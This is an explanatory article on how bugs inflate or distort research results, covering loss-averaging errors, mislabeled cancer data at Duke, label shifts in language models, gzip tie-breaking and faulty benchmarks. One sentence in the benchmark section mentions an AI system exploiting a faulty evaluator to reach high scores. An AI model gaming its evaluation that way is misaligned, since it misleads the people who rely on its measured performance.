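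Training follows the gradient of this loss, so the error does more harm than it would if the program only displayed the number. The correct formula gives every token a weight of 1/100. The faulty formula gives each token in the short piece a weight of 1/20 and each token in the long piece a weight of 1/180, so a token in the short piece counts nine times as much.

The faulty loss can also be too low. If the short piece had an average loss of 2 and the long piece had an average loss of 4, the correct loss would be 3.8, but the faulty code would still give 3.0. The two formulas always give the same result when all pieces have the same number of tokens. They also give the same loss when all pieces have the same average loss, but the gradients may still differ.

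Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, trace the error to code for pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training. Pretraining code packs texts into pieces with the same number of tokens, so the faulty formula gives the right result. The code for fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example prompts and answers, inherited this formula. But in fine-tuning only the answer tokens count toward the loss, and answers vary in length, so the error affects almost every training step.

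### How the mismatch came to light

The error becomes visible when someone trains on the same batch split into different numbers of pieces, but the difference can be so small that neither loss looks wrong by itself. In *Gradient accumulation gives different results compared to full batch*, a PyTorch forum user got a first-step loss of 4.0953 with four pieces of 16 examples and 4.0978 with 16 pieces of four.

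*Bugs in LLM Training* (October 2024), by Daniel and Michael Han of the fine-tuning software company Unsloth, made the problem widely known. The Hans credit someone named Zhaofeng with discovering it in 2021 and Benjamin Marie with rediscovering it shortly before their post.

The Hans trained a model on batches of 16 texts, processed in pieces of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 texts. The loss was always higher with more pieces. Researchers had found that higher numerical precision did not help, which counted against the popular explanation that rounding errors build up as the program adds the gradients. When the Hans removed the division and used the plain sum of the losses, all the curves matched, so the fault had to be in the denominator.

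They also offer a proof that the faulty loss is never lower than the correct one. But the proof does not hold in general, because it assumes that every text has the same total loss, which makes the average loss higher in shorter texts.

Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) appeared the next day and acknowledges that the issue had been in Transformers "for some time". The company had a fix ready in less than 24 hours, but the issue had first been discovered about three years earlier. The loss function now adds up the token losses and divides the sum by the total number of tokens in all the pieces. A program therefore now has to load all the pieces and count their tokens before computing the loss, instead of loading one piece at a time.

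The fix had complications. *PyTorch, Gradient Accumulation, and the dreaded lack of reproducability* (2024), by a developer who worked on the fix, points out that the same error occurs when several GPUs each average the loss over their own share of the data. For an exact result, the GPUs have to exchange their token counts, which takes extra time. A user then reported in the forum thread *Bug in gradient accumulation training_step in huggingface Trainer?* that a version from after the fix multiplied the loss by the number of pieces. The library now also excludes the first token of each text from its count, because the model never has to predict it.

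The error lasted longer in some other training programs. Limozin and colleagues report that it was fixed in verl in November 2025 and was still present in OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory in April 2026.

### How much the averaging error matters

*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of openly released language models, describes a practical effect of this error. The developers noticed that models they had fine-tuned with their own code did worse than models trained in other settings. They found that the error was largely responsible and switched to a summed loss.

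Limozin and colleagues measured the effect by fine-tuning a model in OpenRLHF with and without the error. Fixing it raised the average score on six tests, five of them in mathematics, from 48.3 to 49.1. The score varied by about as much between repeated runs, so the gain in this one comparison could be due to chance.

A second bug, in the DeepSpeed library that OpenRLHF uses, had a much larger effect. It also involved gradient accumulation. When the program kept part of its calculation in ordinary memory to save space on the GPU, only the gradient of the first piece reached the step that updates the weights. Fixing this bug alone raised the score to 53.4, and fixing both raised it to 54.0.

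The two bugs made new methods look better than they were. Several papers reported that mixing fine-tuning with reinforcement learning (training on rewards for correct answers) worked better than the standard approach of doing one after the other. In many of these papers, the bugs weakened the baselines, while the new methods ran on different software that did not have the DeepSpeed bug. With both bugs fixed, the standard approach beat the best published mixed method by 3.8 points on mathematics tests. The averaging error accounts for only a small part of the change in results.

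### Equal weight for each text

In the Hacker News discussion of *Bugs in LLM Training*, one participant argued that the old behavior was "a feature, not a bug" because it weighted every example equally, while the fix weights every token equally.

Giving each text the same weight is a legitimate choice. The code in *Efficient Sequence Packing without Cross-contamination* (2021) divides each text's loss by the number of tokens in that text, and a comment there describes this as standard. GRPO, a common method of reinforcement learning for language models, also does this by design. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) summarizes the criticism that each token in a long answer then has less influence, so the model learns too little from long correct answers and gets too small a penalty for long wrong ones.

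Weighting all tokens equally has its own drawback, because long answers then dominate the loss. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes two training runs that differ only in the line of code that chooses between these averages. The model drifts toward concise answers in one run and rambling answers in the other.

Another participant in the Hacker News discussion replied that there isn't really a choice. With equal weight per token, training maximizes the probability that the model assigns to the data, whereas the faulty code raises some probabilities to arbitrary powers. This is a good argument for ordinary training on text, but it is weaker for reinforcement learning, where the goal is to earn rewards.

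But the faulty code gives equal weight to every *piece*, which gives equal weight to every text only if each piece contains exactly one text. The table shows how much each text in a batch of four, with 10, 30, 70 and 90 tokens, contributes to the gradient under the faulty formula.

| How the program divides the batch | 10 tokens | 30 tokens | 70 tokens | 90 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four pieces of one text | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
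| Two pieces of two texts | 12.5% | 37.5% | 21.9% | 28.1% |
| One piece | 5% | 15% | 35% | 45% |

The weight of the 30-token text is 25%, 37.5% or 15%, depending only on how many texts the program processes at once. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also warns that gradient accumulation can reverse the balance between short and long texts. A setting meant only to save memory should not affect what the model learns, so the code was wrong whichever weighting is better. A researcher who wants equal weight per text can average the loss within each text and then over all the texts in the batch, so that each text counts for 25% however the program divides the batch.

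Even the corrected formula does not weight all tokens equally over a whole training run. It divides each batch's total loss by its number of tokens, so a token counts for more in a batch with fewer tokens. As a diagnostic, *Rethinking Length-Based Training* (2026), a study of language models for speech, also uses a loss that divides every batch's total by the same fixed number, which gives every token the same weight.

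## Labels attached to the wrong examples

A dataset can have correct measurements and labels and still be useless if the labels are attached to the wrong examples. In the flower experiment, only row order connects the species names to the measurements, so the program still runs if someone reorders only one of them.

### How labels and data come apart

Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, statisticians at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, have repeatedly found such errors in studies of gene activity. *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines* (Baggerly and Coombes, 2009) describes several causes. A researcher may sort one column of a table without the others, or delete a single cell from an Excel file and move the rest of that column up one row. In one 2002 dataset, a shift of this kind gave about a third of the data the wrong annotation. In another study, three missing files had probably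 shifted most of the sample names by three places. A researcher can also swap the codes for two classes. Many programs store classes as 0 and 1, and a reader can't tell from the numbers alone which one means "sensitive to the drug".

The damage from an offset depends on the order of the rows. Suppose the 75 test flowers are sorted by species and the labels move up by one row. Only the last flower of the first species and the last of the second get wrong labels, and the last flower in the set gets no label. If the flowers are in random order, the same offset mislabels about two thirds of them.

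### What wrong labels do to a score

Take a test with two classes and a model whose true accuracy is *a*. Suppose that a share *r* of the test labels, chosen at random, is wrong. Where the label is correct, the model scores a point if its answer is right, which has probability *a*. Where the label is wrong, it scores a point only if its answer is also wrong, which has probability 1 − *a*. Therefore

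measured accuracy = *a*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*)*r*

For a model that is right 90% of the time, this gives:

| Share of wrong labels | 0% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured accuracy | 90% | 82% | 70% | 50% | 10% |

Random labeling errors pull the score toward 50%. If someone swapped the two codes in the test data alone, every label is wrong and the score is 10%, which is far enough below chance that most researchers would notice. If the training data has the same swap, the model learns the swapped codes and still scores 90%, but its answers mean the opposite of what everyone thinks.

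The formula assumes that the errors are unrelated to the measurements. When they are related, they can raise a score. Suppose the full Iris table lists the flowers by species, and someone sorts the measurements by sepal width but leaves the labels in place. The 50 flowers with the narrowest sepals are now labeled as the first species, the next 50 as the second, and the rest as the third. A model can then match nearly every label, including those in the test set, by learning two cutoffs for sepal width and nothing about the species.

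### The Duke chemotherapy predictors

*Genomic signatures to guide the use of chemotherapeutics* (2006), by Anil Potti, Joseph Nevins and colleagues at Duke University, announced a way to predict which cancer patients a drug would help. It relied on public data showing how a panel of 60 tumor cell lines (cells that laboratories keep growing) respond to each chemotherapy drug. For each drug, the researchers

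1. picked the cell lines that were most sensitive and most resistant to it,
2. found the genes whose activity differed most between the two groups, and
3. used these genes to build a model that classifies a patient's tumor as sensitive or resistant.

Doctors at MD Anderson wanted to use the method and asked Baggerly and Coombes for help. The two statisticians could not reproduce the results, and after months of correspondence with Duke they published their objections in a letter, *Microarrays: retracing steps* (Coombes, Wang and Baggerly, 2007).

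One problem was that some of the gene lists were off by one row. Baggerly (2025), in *The Importance of Reproducibility in High-Throughput Biology*, shows part of one list next to the list he and Coombes got from the same data:

| Duke's list | Baggerly and Coombes's list |
|---|---|
| 1881_at | 1882_g_at |
| 31321_at | 31322_at |
| 31725_s_at | 31726_at |
| 32307_r_at | 32308_r_at |

A report by MD Anderson describes a feature of Duke's software that may have contributed to the error. When the software read an Excel table, it kept the numbers but dropped the column of gene names. The first row of numbers held the class codes rather than a gene's values, so anyone who put the names back afterward could easily be one row off.

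This error did not change the predictions, because the model used the numbers and not the names, but it did affect the biological explanation. A later Duke paper on the drug cisplatin listed 45 entries. Baggerly and Coombes found that these hardly separated the sensitive cell lines from the resistant ones, while the entries one row away separated them clearly. The offset accounted for 41 of the 45. The other four were for DNA repair genes, which the paper had singled out as a plausible reason the predictor worked. The software had selected none of these four, and the chips used in the study did not measure two of them.

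The swapped labels were more dangerous because they could lead doctors to give a drug to the patients it would not help. In the training data for doxorubicin, or adriamycin, the "sensitive" group included a cell line named NCI/ADR-RES, where "ADR-RES" stands for "adriamycin resistant". For every drug that Baggerly and Coombes could check in more than one place, at least one source had the sensitive and resistant groups reversed.

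The test data for doxorubicin had similar problems. The Duke paper listed 23 sensitive and 99 resistant leukemia samples, but the study it cited as the source had 94 sensitive and 28 resistant ones. Potti and Nevins replied that their labels were accurate, but the file they posted had only 84 different samples among its 122 entries, and one appeared four times, once as sensitive and three times as resistant. Their corrected list of 95 samples still had 15 duplicates, six of which had both labels.

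### 22 out of 24

The paper's most impressive result was for docetaxel, where the model reportedly classified 22 of 24 breast cancer patients correctly (92%). In a follow-up to their letter, *Microarrays: Retracing Steps (Again)*, Baggerly and Coombes matched Duke's data to the original patient records and found that 10 of the 24 had the wrong status before the modeling began. One of the ten was a patient Duke had left out, and another patient appeared twice, once as sensitive and once as resistant. The training labels were also reversed.

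With *r* = 10/24, a predictor that is right 90% of the time would score about 57%, and a perfect one would score only 58%, or 14 out of 24. A model that agrees with 22 of the labels can be right about at most 16 or so patients. The reported score therefore needs an explanation other than the ability to predict who responds to docetaxel.

Coombes and colleagues had already proposed one in their letter, before they knew about the ten labels. They suspected two forms of data leakage:

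- Duke's software produced only 31 of the 50 genes on the docetaxel list. Of the other 19, 14 came from the paper that had first described the 24 test patients, which named them as genes that distinguish responders from nonresponders.
- The model combined genes into weighted sums, and the software calculated the weights from the training and test data together.

They argued that the two together could produce better-than-chance predictions, even in the wrong direction. When they kept the training and test data apart, the predictions were no better than those from randomly chosen cell lines.

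In their reply, printed with the letter, Potti and Nevins conceded the off-by-one error but said the gene lists played no part in the predictions. They also defended calculating the weights from all the data, saying that this step adjusted for differences between cell lines and real tumors without using the patients' responses.

They had a point about the weights. Processing training and test data together without the labels often does little harm, as when Rosenblatt and colleagues corrected brain scans for scanner site. Coombes and colleagues could not reach the reported score of 22 out of 24 this way either. MD Anderson's *Modifications to Irreproducibility of Chemopredictors* (2007) reports 17 of 24 correct with Duke's own data and cell lines. But the reply does not explain how genes from the test set's own paper got onto a list that should have come from the training data alone. The leaks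 were reasonable to suspect, but nobody showed that they were enough to produce that score.

### Patients and retractions

Meanwhile, Duke had started three clinical trials that used the predictors to choose drugs for patients with breast or lung cancer. The trials enrolled 127 patients according to the Institute of Medicine's *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012), though Baggerly gives the total as 117. Baggerly and Coombes learned of the trials in June 2009 and published their full analysis that September. Duke suspended the trials in October, after the National Cancer Institute also raised concerns, and asked two outside statisticians to review the predictors.

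During this review, Duke's researchers posted new data on the 59 ovarian cancer samples they had used to test the cisplatin predictor. Baggerly found that 43 of the samples were mislabeled, and that he could not match the other 16 because the genes were mislabeled. He reported this to Duke, but according to the Institute of Medicine, the university's leaders did not pass his report on to the reviewers for fear of biasing them. The reviewers concluded that the approach was likely to succeed, and the trials resumed in early 2010. Duke suspended them again in July, then ended two in November and the third the following February.

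Potti resigned in November 2010. *Nature Medicine* retracted the 2006 paper in January 2011, but the retraction notice still called the underlying approach valid (quoted in Duke Fact Checker, *2nd Potti paper retracted*, 2011). In *Retraction* (2011), Salter, Acharya and colleagues withdrew a related paper and explained that two of the predictors had failed once the test data were labeled correctly. Retraction Watch's *It's official* (2015) counted more than ten retractions.

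### Which errors were honest

One dataset covers 133 breast cancer patients, 34 of whom had responded to treatment. The Institute of Medicine reports that the Duke version had the wrong labels for 12 responders and 12 nonresponders. The totals were still 34 and 99, so counting the labels would not have revealed the errors. The doxorubicin predictor passed its test only with the wrong labels.

Random label errors would lower a good predictor's score. If 24 of 133 labels (18%) were wrong at random, a predictor with a true accuracy of 90% would score 76%. Wrong labels raise the score only if they fall mainly on patients whom the model has misclassified. If all of them do, the measured accuracy rises by the label error rate *r*, here 18 percentage points.

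The US Office of Research Integrity concluded in its *Findings of Research Misconduct* (2015) that Potti deliberately reversed these 24 labels to make the predictor look more accurate. It also found that he switched the outcomes of 46 of 89 samples for a lung cancer predictor and altered cisplatin data that he gave to the National Cancer Institute. Potti settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

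In 2007, Coombes and colleagues wrote that they did not believe any of the errors they had found were intentional, and accident is still the most likely explanation for some of them. The offset in the gene lists did not improve the score. According to MD Anderson, Duke's researchers apparently tried to fix it by hand and introduced new mistakes. The duplicated leukemia samples could be an accident too, because the public database lists the same samples in several places. The codes are also easy to swap by accident when the software's documentation doesn't specify which number means "sensitive".

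It is harder to tell whether the ten wrong docetaxel labels were deliberate. The Office of Research Integrity found that Potti had disregarded accepted scientific methods in reporting the docetaxel predictor, but it does not list these labels among the data he altered. A higher score does not prove intent either. In another retracted paper by Potti, Nevins and others, correctly aligning the data lowered the accuracy from 77.8% to 72.2%, according to the Duke Chronicle, the university's independent newspaper. An accidental mix-up can raise a score by luck, and it is more likely to go unnoticed if researchers recheck their labels only after a disappointing result.

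Baggerly and Coombes conclude that the most common errors are simple, and that poor documentation makes them hard to find. They tightened their own group's reporting rules in response to such cases.

### Language models that are off by one token

Training language models also involves an offset by one. The model has to predict the next token at each position, so the labels are the same text as the inputs, shifted by one position. In Raschka's example in *next token prediction*, a text of five tokens provides four inputs (the first to the fourth token) and four labels (the second to the fifth).

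A program can get this wrong by not shifting the labels at all or by shifting them twice. For the text "the cat sat on the mat", the labels would be:

| Token the model has just read | the | cat | sat | on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | cat | sat | on | the |
| Label without a shift | the | cat | sat | on |
| Label after a double shift | sat | on | the | mat |

If a language model's labels aren't shifted by one token, each label is the token the model has just read, so the model only has to copy its input and the loss falls to almost zero. A loss of 0.01 means that the model typically gives the correct token a probability of 99%, and no model can predict ordinary text that well. A model trained this way repeats the last token over and over when it generates text.

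After a double shift, the model has to predict the word after next without being given the next word. This is harder, but the preceding words, such as "the cat", still provide some information about that word. The loss can therefore fall during training, though it should level off at a higher value than with the correct labels. The curve may look normal, but the finished model leaves out words when it writes.

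Both errors are easy to make because programs differ in where they shift the labels. In Hugging Face's Transformers library, the model shifts them itself, so users should supply an unshifted copy of the text. In *Shifting labels for causal LM when using label smoother*, seungeunrho describes a past bug in the library's own training program. Label smoothing, an option that trains the model to be slightly less certain of each answer, moved the loss calculation out of the model and into the training program, which did not shift the labels. Anyone who used the option with this kind of model was therefore training it to repeat its input. In *Bug Report*, kxzxvbk describes a missing shift that took three days to find in the code of another model on Hugging Face's site.

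A user in the forum thread *Where does the Transformers do the target text shifting in causal LM?* made the opposite mistake. While fine-tuning a German version of the language model GPT-2 on 50,000 samples, the user shifted the labels by hand, and the model then shifted them again. The loss did not go down at all, so the user reread the documentation and found the error. If the loss had gone down slowly, the user would have had much less reason to look.

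## Errors in the code that computes the score

A bug in the scoring code can produce a wrong score even when the model is sound. In 2023, such a bug led to the claim that a text classifier based on gzip, an ordinary file-compression program, outperforms BERT, a language model pretrained on billions of words.

### Classifying texts by compressing them

Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *"Low-Resource" Text Classification*, proposed a method that needs no training. Compression programs save space on repeated passages, so if two texts share many words, the second adds little to the compressed length of the first. Let *C*(*x*) be the compressed length of text *x*, and let *xy* be the two texts joined together. The distance between them is

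(*C*(*xy*) − min{*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*)}) / max{*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*)}

The numerator is roughly the number of bytes that the longer text adds once the program has compressed the shorter one. The denominator adjusts for the length of the texts.

Zhiying Jiang, the lead author, gives an example on her blog, bazingagin. A sentence about a flying microrobot takes 122 bytes when joined with one about a tiny flying robot, and 130 bytes when joined with one about a swimming medal. The two added sentences each take 72 bytes alone, so the one about the tiny flying robot is closer to the microrobot sentence.

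The program classifies a new text by calculating the text's distance to every training text and taking the most common label among the *k* nearest. Jiang and colleagues used *k* = 2 throughout. They reported that the gzip method was more accurate than BERT on all five datasets that were unlike BERT's training data, including news in Kinyarwanda, Kirundi and Swahili.

### When the two neighbors disagree

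With two voters, every disagreement is a tie. The published code counted a tie as correct if either label matched the right one, which meant it used the right answer to break the tie. It had a setting for breaking ties at random, but the published scores were computed without it.

Let *S* be the share of test texts for which both neighbors have the right label, and *T* the share for which exactly one does. The paper's accuracy is *S* + *T*. A program that doesn't know the answer and picks between the two neighbors at random gets half of the second group right, so its expected accuracy is *S* + *T*/2.

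Sinai, who rewrote the method in another programming language, gives the counts for AG News, a set of news stories with 7,600 test texts:

| Neighbors with the right label | Test texts | Counted as correct in the paper | Expected with random tie-breaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 6,003 | 6,003 | 6,003 |
| Exactly one | 1,117 | 1,117 | 558.5 |
| Neither | 480 | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy | | 93.7% | 86.3% |

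Here *S* is 79.0% and *T* is 14.7%, so the rule adds more than seven percentage points. Among the 14 methods in the paper's comparison, gzip drops from third place to eleventh.

Ken Schutte had raised the problem in a blog post. According to Ericsson (2023), in *Low-Resource Text Classification*, Schutte also found it odd to use two neighbors at all. Picking one of two neighbors at random gives the average of their separate accuracies, so including the second neighbor, which is usually less reliable, tends to lower accuracy. In *Reimplentation of npc_gzip of gzip + knn*, Schutte's own version of the program, the nearest neighbor alone gets 87.6% on AG News, which is better than two neighbors with random tie-breaking.

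Opitz (2023), in *Gzip versus bag-of-words for text classification with KNN*, recalculated the scores for several datasets:

| Dataset | gzip, as in the paper | gzip, random tie-breaking | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| KinyarwandaNews | 0.891 | 0.828 | 0.838 |
| KirundiNews | 0.905 | 0.807 | 0.879 |
| SwahiliNews | 0.927 | 0.842 | 0.897 |
| DengueFilipino | 0.998 | 0.851 | 0.979 |
| 20News | 0.685 | 0.563 | 0.868 |

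On the first four, gzip goes from scoring above BERT to scoring below it. The drop on KirundiNews implies that exactly one neighbor had the correct label for about 20% of the test texts.

Opitz also tried a much simpler distance, based on how many words two texts have in common. Under the paper's rule, this method scored 0.930 on KirundiNews, which would also have beaten BERT. With random tie-breaking, it scored 0.840.

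### The lead author's defense

Raschka attributes the inflated numbers to a coding bug. Jiang disputes this and makes several points in her post:

- The code did what she intended. An appendix to the paper documents the rule.
- The result is an upper bound, the accuracy of someone lucky enough to guess right in every tie.
- The same rule applied to the other nearest-neighbor methods in the paper, which used word2vec and SentenceBERT to measure distance.
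- It is not "top-2 accuracy", as critics had called it. That measure gives credit if the right label is among a model's two highest-ranked labels, whereas here a neighbor actually has to have it. She accepts that with *k* = 2 the code gives the same number as counting how often at least one of the two neighbors is right.
- Random tie-breaking makes scores unstable. Repeating each of the 85 experiments with small training sets five times would have meant 425 runs.

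She nevertheless agrees that it was unfair to compare only the upper bound with other methods, and says that leaving out the random and worst-case results was her mistake. She adds that fairness is partly convention, since few people object that BERT was trained on billions of words and gzip on none.

The appendix has only one sentence about the scoring rule. It says that the researchers report the "maximum possible accuracy getting from the experiments for each method", which a reader could easily take to mean the best of several runs. The short program printed in the paper picks a single label without using the correct answer, so it doesn't show the rule either.

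The upper bound is the more serious problem. If gzip's upper bound were below BERT's score, BERT would clearly be better, but if it is above, gzip's real accuracy may still be lower than BERT's. Ties can't raise BERT's score, because BERT always predicts a single label.

Using the same rule for the other nearest-neighbor methods makes the comparison among them fairer, but it can still change their ranking, because some methods have more ties than others. On KinyarwandaNews, Opitz's word-overlap method beats gzip by 0.893 to 0.891 under the paper's rule but loses by 0.825 to 0.828 with random tie-breaking. The instability of random tie-breaking doesn't justify the rule either, because *S* + *T*/2 gives the average result exactly, without extra runs.

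Jiang and colleagues tuned the neural networks' settings on a test set, which put gzip at a disadvantage. They acknowledge that this makes the networks look more accurate than they are.

Jiang's added results use random tie-breaking. With the full training data, gzip comes first only on SogouNews, a set of Chinese news in Latin letters. Even that lead is doubtful, since Schutte's version scores 0.951 there with the nearest neighbor alone, against 0.952 for BERT. With only five training texts per class, Jiang still finds gzip ahead of every other method on four of the five datasets. But on one of those four, KirundiNews, Opitz's average for gzip is 0.277, well below BERT's 0.386. The results therefore support the original claim at most for very small training sets, and the evidence there is mixed.

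### Test texts that were also training texts

Schutte then found a separate problem in the data. DengueFilipino's training and test sets were the same 4,015 texts, an extreme case of leakage through duplicates. The paper lists 500 test texts. After selfhwa relayed the problem to the dataset's Hugging Face page in *Test data split maybe wrong?*, the maintainers confirmed and fixed a bug in the script that loads the data.

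This explains the 0.998. Each test text's nearest neighbor was normally the text itself, with the right label, and under the paper's rule one right neighbor is enough for a prediction to count as correct. Neither this score nor BERT's 0.979 on the same dataset measures how well the method classifies new texts.

Training and test texts overlapped in more than one dataset. Schutte's tables show that 631 of the 698 distinct test texts in KirundiNews (90%) also appear in the training data, as do 24% of those in KinyarwandaNews. The corrected comparison on KirundiNews, 0.807 for gzip and 0.879 for BERT, is therefore weak evidence of which method works better on unfamiliar Kirundi news.

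### Ties in another field

The same kind of error had already misled researchers working on knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts such as "Paris is the capital of France". A model receives a fact with one part missing, scores every possible answer, and ranks them. A common measure is the average of 1/rank, where rank is the position of the right answer. It is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

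*A Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods* (Sun, Vashishth and colleagues, 2019) found that the evaluation code for several new models put the right answer at the top of any tie. A model that gives every answer the same score would therefore get a perfect result.

Some of the new models partly did this. Most of their internal values were zero, so many answers got identical scores. In one example, 8,520 of 14,541 wrong answers were tied with the right one. When Sun and colleagues placed the right answer at a random position within each tie, the result for CapsE fell from 0.523 to 0.150, and that for ConvKB fell from 0.396 to 0.243. ConvE, an older model with almost no ties, stayed at about 0.32, so CapsE was in fact far worse than ConvE, although it had first appeared far better.

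There was a clue in the published results. ConvKB was 22% better than ConvE on one standard dataset and 42% worse on another.

### What turns up when others rerun experiments

Few people rerun published experiments, so we can't easily tell how common such errors are. Ehud Reiter takes part in ReproHum, a project that repeats studies in which people judge the output of language software. He reports in *Do a sanity check on your experiments* that the project looked at reproducing experiments from five papers and found code bugs, reporting errors or other mistakes of execution in every one. In one case, two systems had exactly the same score, which looked suspicious and turned out to be caused by a bug in the code that prepared their outputs for evaluation.

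*Common Flaws in NLP Evaluation Experiments* (Reiter, 2024) lists other examples: code that showed the wrong texts to the judges, code that combined their ratings incorrectly, and numbers in a paper that differed from the experimental results. Reiter points out that reviewers usually cannot catch such errors, because they rarely see the code or detailed data and have little time to examine them.

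Five papers are a small sample, and finding flaws in all five does not mean that all five had a wrong score, since the flaws also include poorly designed rating forms and breaches of judges' privacy. But only 13% of the authors ReproHum contacted were willing and able to provide the missing details of their experiments, and these may well be the more careful ones. Reiter suspects that experiments with automatic scoring are just as bad.

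Research on automatic summaries provides evidence of errors in scoring code. The usual score in this field is ROUGE, which measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with that of a reference text. Grusky (2023) reviewed more than two thousand publications that use ROUGE and concluded that thousands of papers rely on software packages whose defects produce provably incorrect scores. Few papers cite the package they used, so it is nearly impossible to tell which scores are wrong.

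Broader studies of reproducibility also find high failure rates, but they do not isolate scoring errors, and a failure may only mean that data or details are missing. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a study in which researchers could reproduce the results of only 26% of 204 papers in *Science*. It also cites an attempt to reimplement 255 machine learning papers from their text alone, which succeeded for 63.5% of them. In a newer experiment, an AI agent tried to reproduce selected calculations from 111 computational physics papers and raised substantive concerns about roughly two fifths of the papers.

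### Faulty benchmarks for language models

A benchmark is a shared set of test problems with its own scoring code, so one error affects every model tested on it. SciCode, a widely used benchmark, tests language models on writing programs for research problems in the natural sciences and mathematics. By mid-2026, the strongest models had all stalled at around 60% of its subproblems, and GPT-5.6 Sol did no better than its predecessor.

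*SciCode-Verified* (Hu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that an expert check of all 65 test problems found 263 defects. Of these, 192 could cause the benchmark to reject a correct answer. Some reference answers were wrong, and some tests required a particular choice that the problem had left open. For example, the matrix calculation in one problem can validly end with either of two signs, but the test accepted only one.

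Two features of the benchmark made these defects worse. Each subproblem builds on the ones before it, and a model gets credit for a whole problem only if it passes every subproblem. Hu and colleagues dropped one problem that had no unique answer, corrected the rest and retested twelve models:

| Model | Subproblems, original | Subproblems, corrected | Whole problems, original | Whole problems, corrected |
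|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.2% | 98.3% | 23.4% | 92.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 59.2% | 89.5% | 23.4% | 81.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 60.3% | 89.2% | 21.9% | 76.6% |
| Seed 2.1 Pro | 51.9% | 89.9% | 26.6% | 79.7% |

After the correction, Kimi K3 fell from first to tenth on subproblems, and Seed 2.1 Pro fell from first to sixth on whole problems. Most of these scores come from a single run, so small differences in rank mean little, but every model's subproblem score rose by 29 to 40 points, which is far too much to be chance. Repaired scoring explains only part of the rise, because many of the corrections added information missing from the problems.

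An average can also hide errors of this kind. *CodeAssay* (2026) describes an audit of another programming benchmark, in which researchers graded the same programs before and after improving the tests. The average share of programs graded correct barely changed, from 91.0% to 91.2%, but the gap between the best and worst models roughly doubled, from 11.9 to 23.7 percentage points.

Scoring errors can also favor a model. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) reports one involving TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. The scoring data listed the correct answers first for every question, so a model with a slight preference for the first option got an inflated score. One early run got a perfect score of 1.000. An AI system that searches for high scores may learn to exploit a faulty evaluator, as Sakana AI's AI CUDA Engineer did.

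Rerunning the same code does not reveal a scoring error, just as it does not reveal the leaks in the civil war papers. *MuninAI* (2026) tested whether letting an AI research assistant search for sources step by step made its answers more faithful to those sources. Because of an outdated list of search tools, the evaluation compared the answers with only a fraction of the passages the model had read. It found practically no benefit, a difference of 0.010 to 0.023, and gave the same false result with two language models and in three separate runs.

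## Why good results get less checking than bad ones

The data leaks in the civil war studies, the tie rule in the gzip study and the normalized cancer data all made a result look better than it was. Part of the reason for this pattern is that studies that beat the baseline are easier to publish. Researchers also tend to recheck their code after a disappointing score but start writing the paper after a good one. This one-sided checking lets bugs that inflate results survive even when every researcher is honest and every fix they make is correct.

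### How the filter works

Suppose 100 experiments contain 20 bugs, at most one per experiment. Ten raise the score by five points and ten lower it by five, so the errors cancel out in the average. Now suppose the researchers investigate only the disappointing results and find every bug there. They fix the ten bugs that lowered a score but leave the ten that raised one, so the average score is now half a point too high. Fixing half the bugs has introduced a bias into the results.

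Researchers who mostly check bad results still catch some bugs that raise scores and miss some that lower them. A hopeless idea may score badly even with a bug that adds five points, so the researcher investigates and finds the bug. A very good idea may beat the baseline despite a bug that lowers its score, and then nobody looks. The directions are reversed for a bug in the baseline, because lowering the baseline's score makes the new idea look better.

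One-sided checking can turn a correct score into a wrong one. Suppose an experiment has two bugs, one that raises the score by five points and one that lowers it by five, so the score is right by accident. If the score is disappointing, the researcher searches until they find the bug that lowers it, fixes it, and stops because the score has improved. The score is now five points too high. In *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, Klein and Roodman use the term "stopping bias" for analysts' tendency to keep looking for mistakes until the result agrees with what they expected. They think it is probably the most common bias in their field.

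Poldrack (2016), in *The principle of assumed error*, proposes a remedy. Whenever a computational analysis gives a finding that fits the researcher's predictions or seems "cool", the researcher should assume that an error in the code produced it, and then do everything possible to find out what kind of error that could be. Experimental scientists are supposed to treat a new effect this way, by ruling out every other cause they can think of. Poldrack, who works on brain imaging, finds the attitude much less common in computational work. (One of his own checks is to shuffle the labels and see whether the score falls to chance level.)

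Poldrack also writes that one-sided checking is guaranteed to increase the overall error rate. It halved the number of errors in the example with 20 bugs, but he is describing more than a search for bugs. After an unwelcome answer, researchers often try other analyses until one gives a better answer, and each attempt is another chance for a lucky result or a new bug that makes the results look better.

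Checking a good result doesn't have to take long. In *How Ghost Hunting Changed the Way I Do Science*, a master's student describes getting a strong score on held-out data at a weekend programming contest, then spending two hours looking for ordinary explanations for it. The student found that the model was overfitting (it had learned quirks of its training data), fixed the problem and finished fifth.

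### How suspicious a large gain should be

The probability that a bug caused a large gain depends on how often bugs cause large gains and how often other things do. Suppose that 20 out of 100 experiments have a bug that changes the score, and that one in ten of these bugs produces a large gain. Suppose also that an experiment without such a bug produces a large gain half the time if the idea works, and one time in 100, by luck, if it doesn't. The table gives the expected number of large gains.

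| Source of the large gain | If 10% of ideas work | If 2% of ideas work |
|---|---|---|
| A bug (20 experiments) | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| A working idea, soundly tested | 4.00 | 0.80 |
| Luck, in a sound test of a bad idea | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Total | 6.72 | 3.58 |
| Share due to bugs | 30% | 56% |

The bugs are the same in both columns, but they account for a larger share of the successes when fewer successes are real. A researcher in a field where almost nothing works therefore has more reason to distrust a success.

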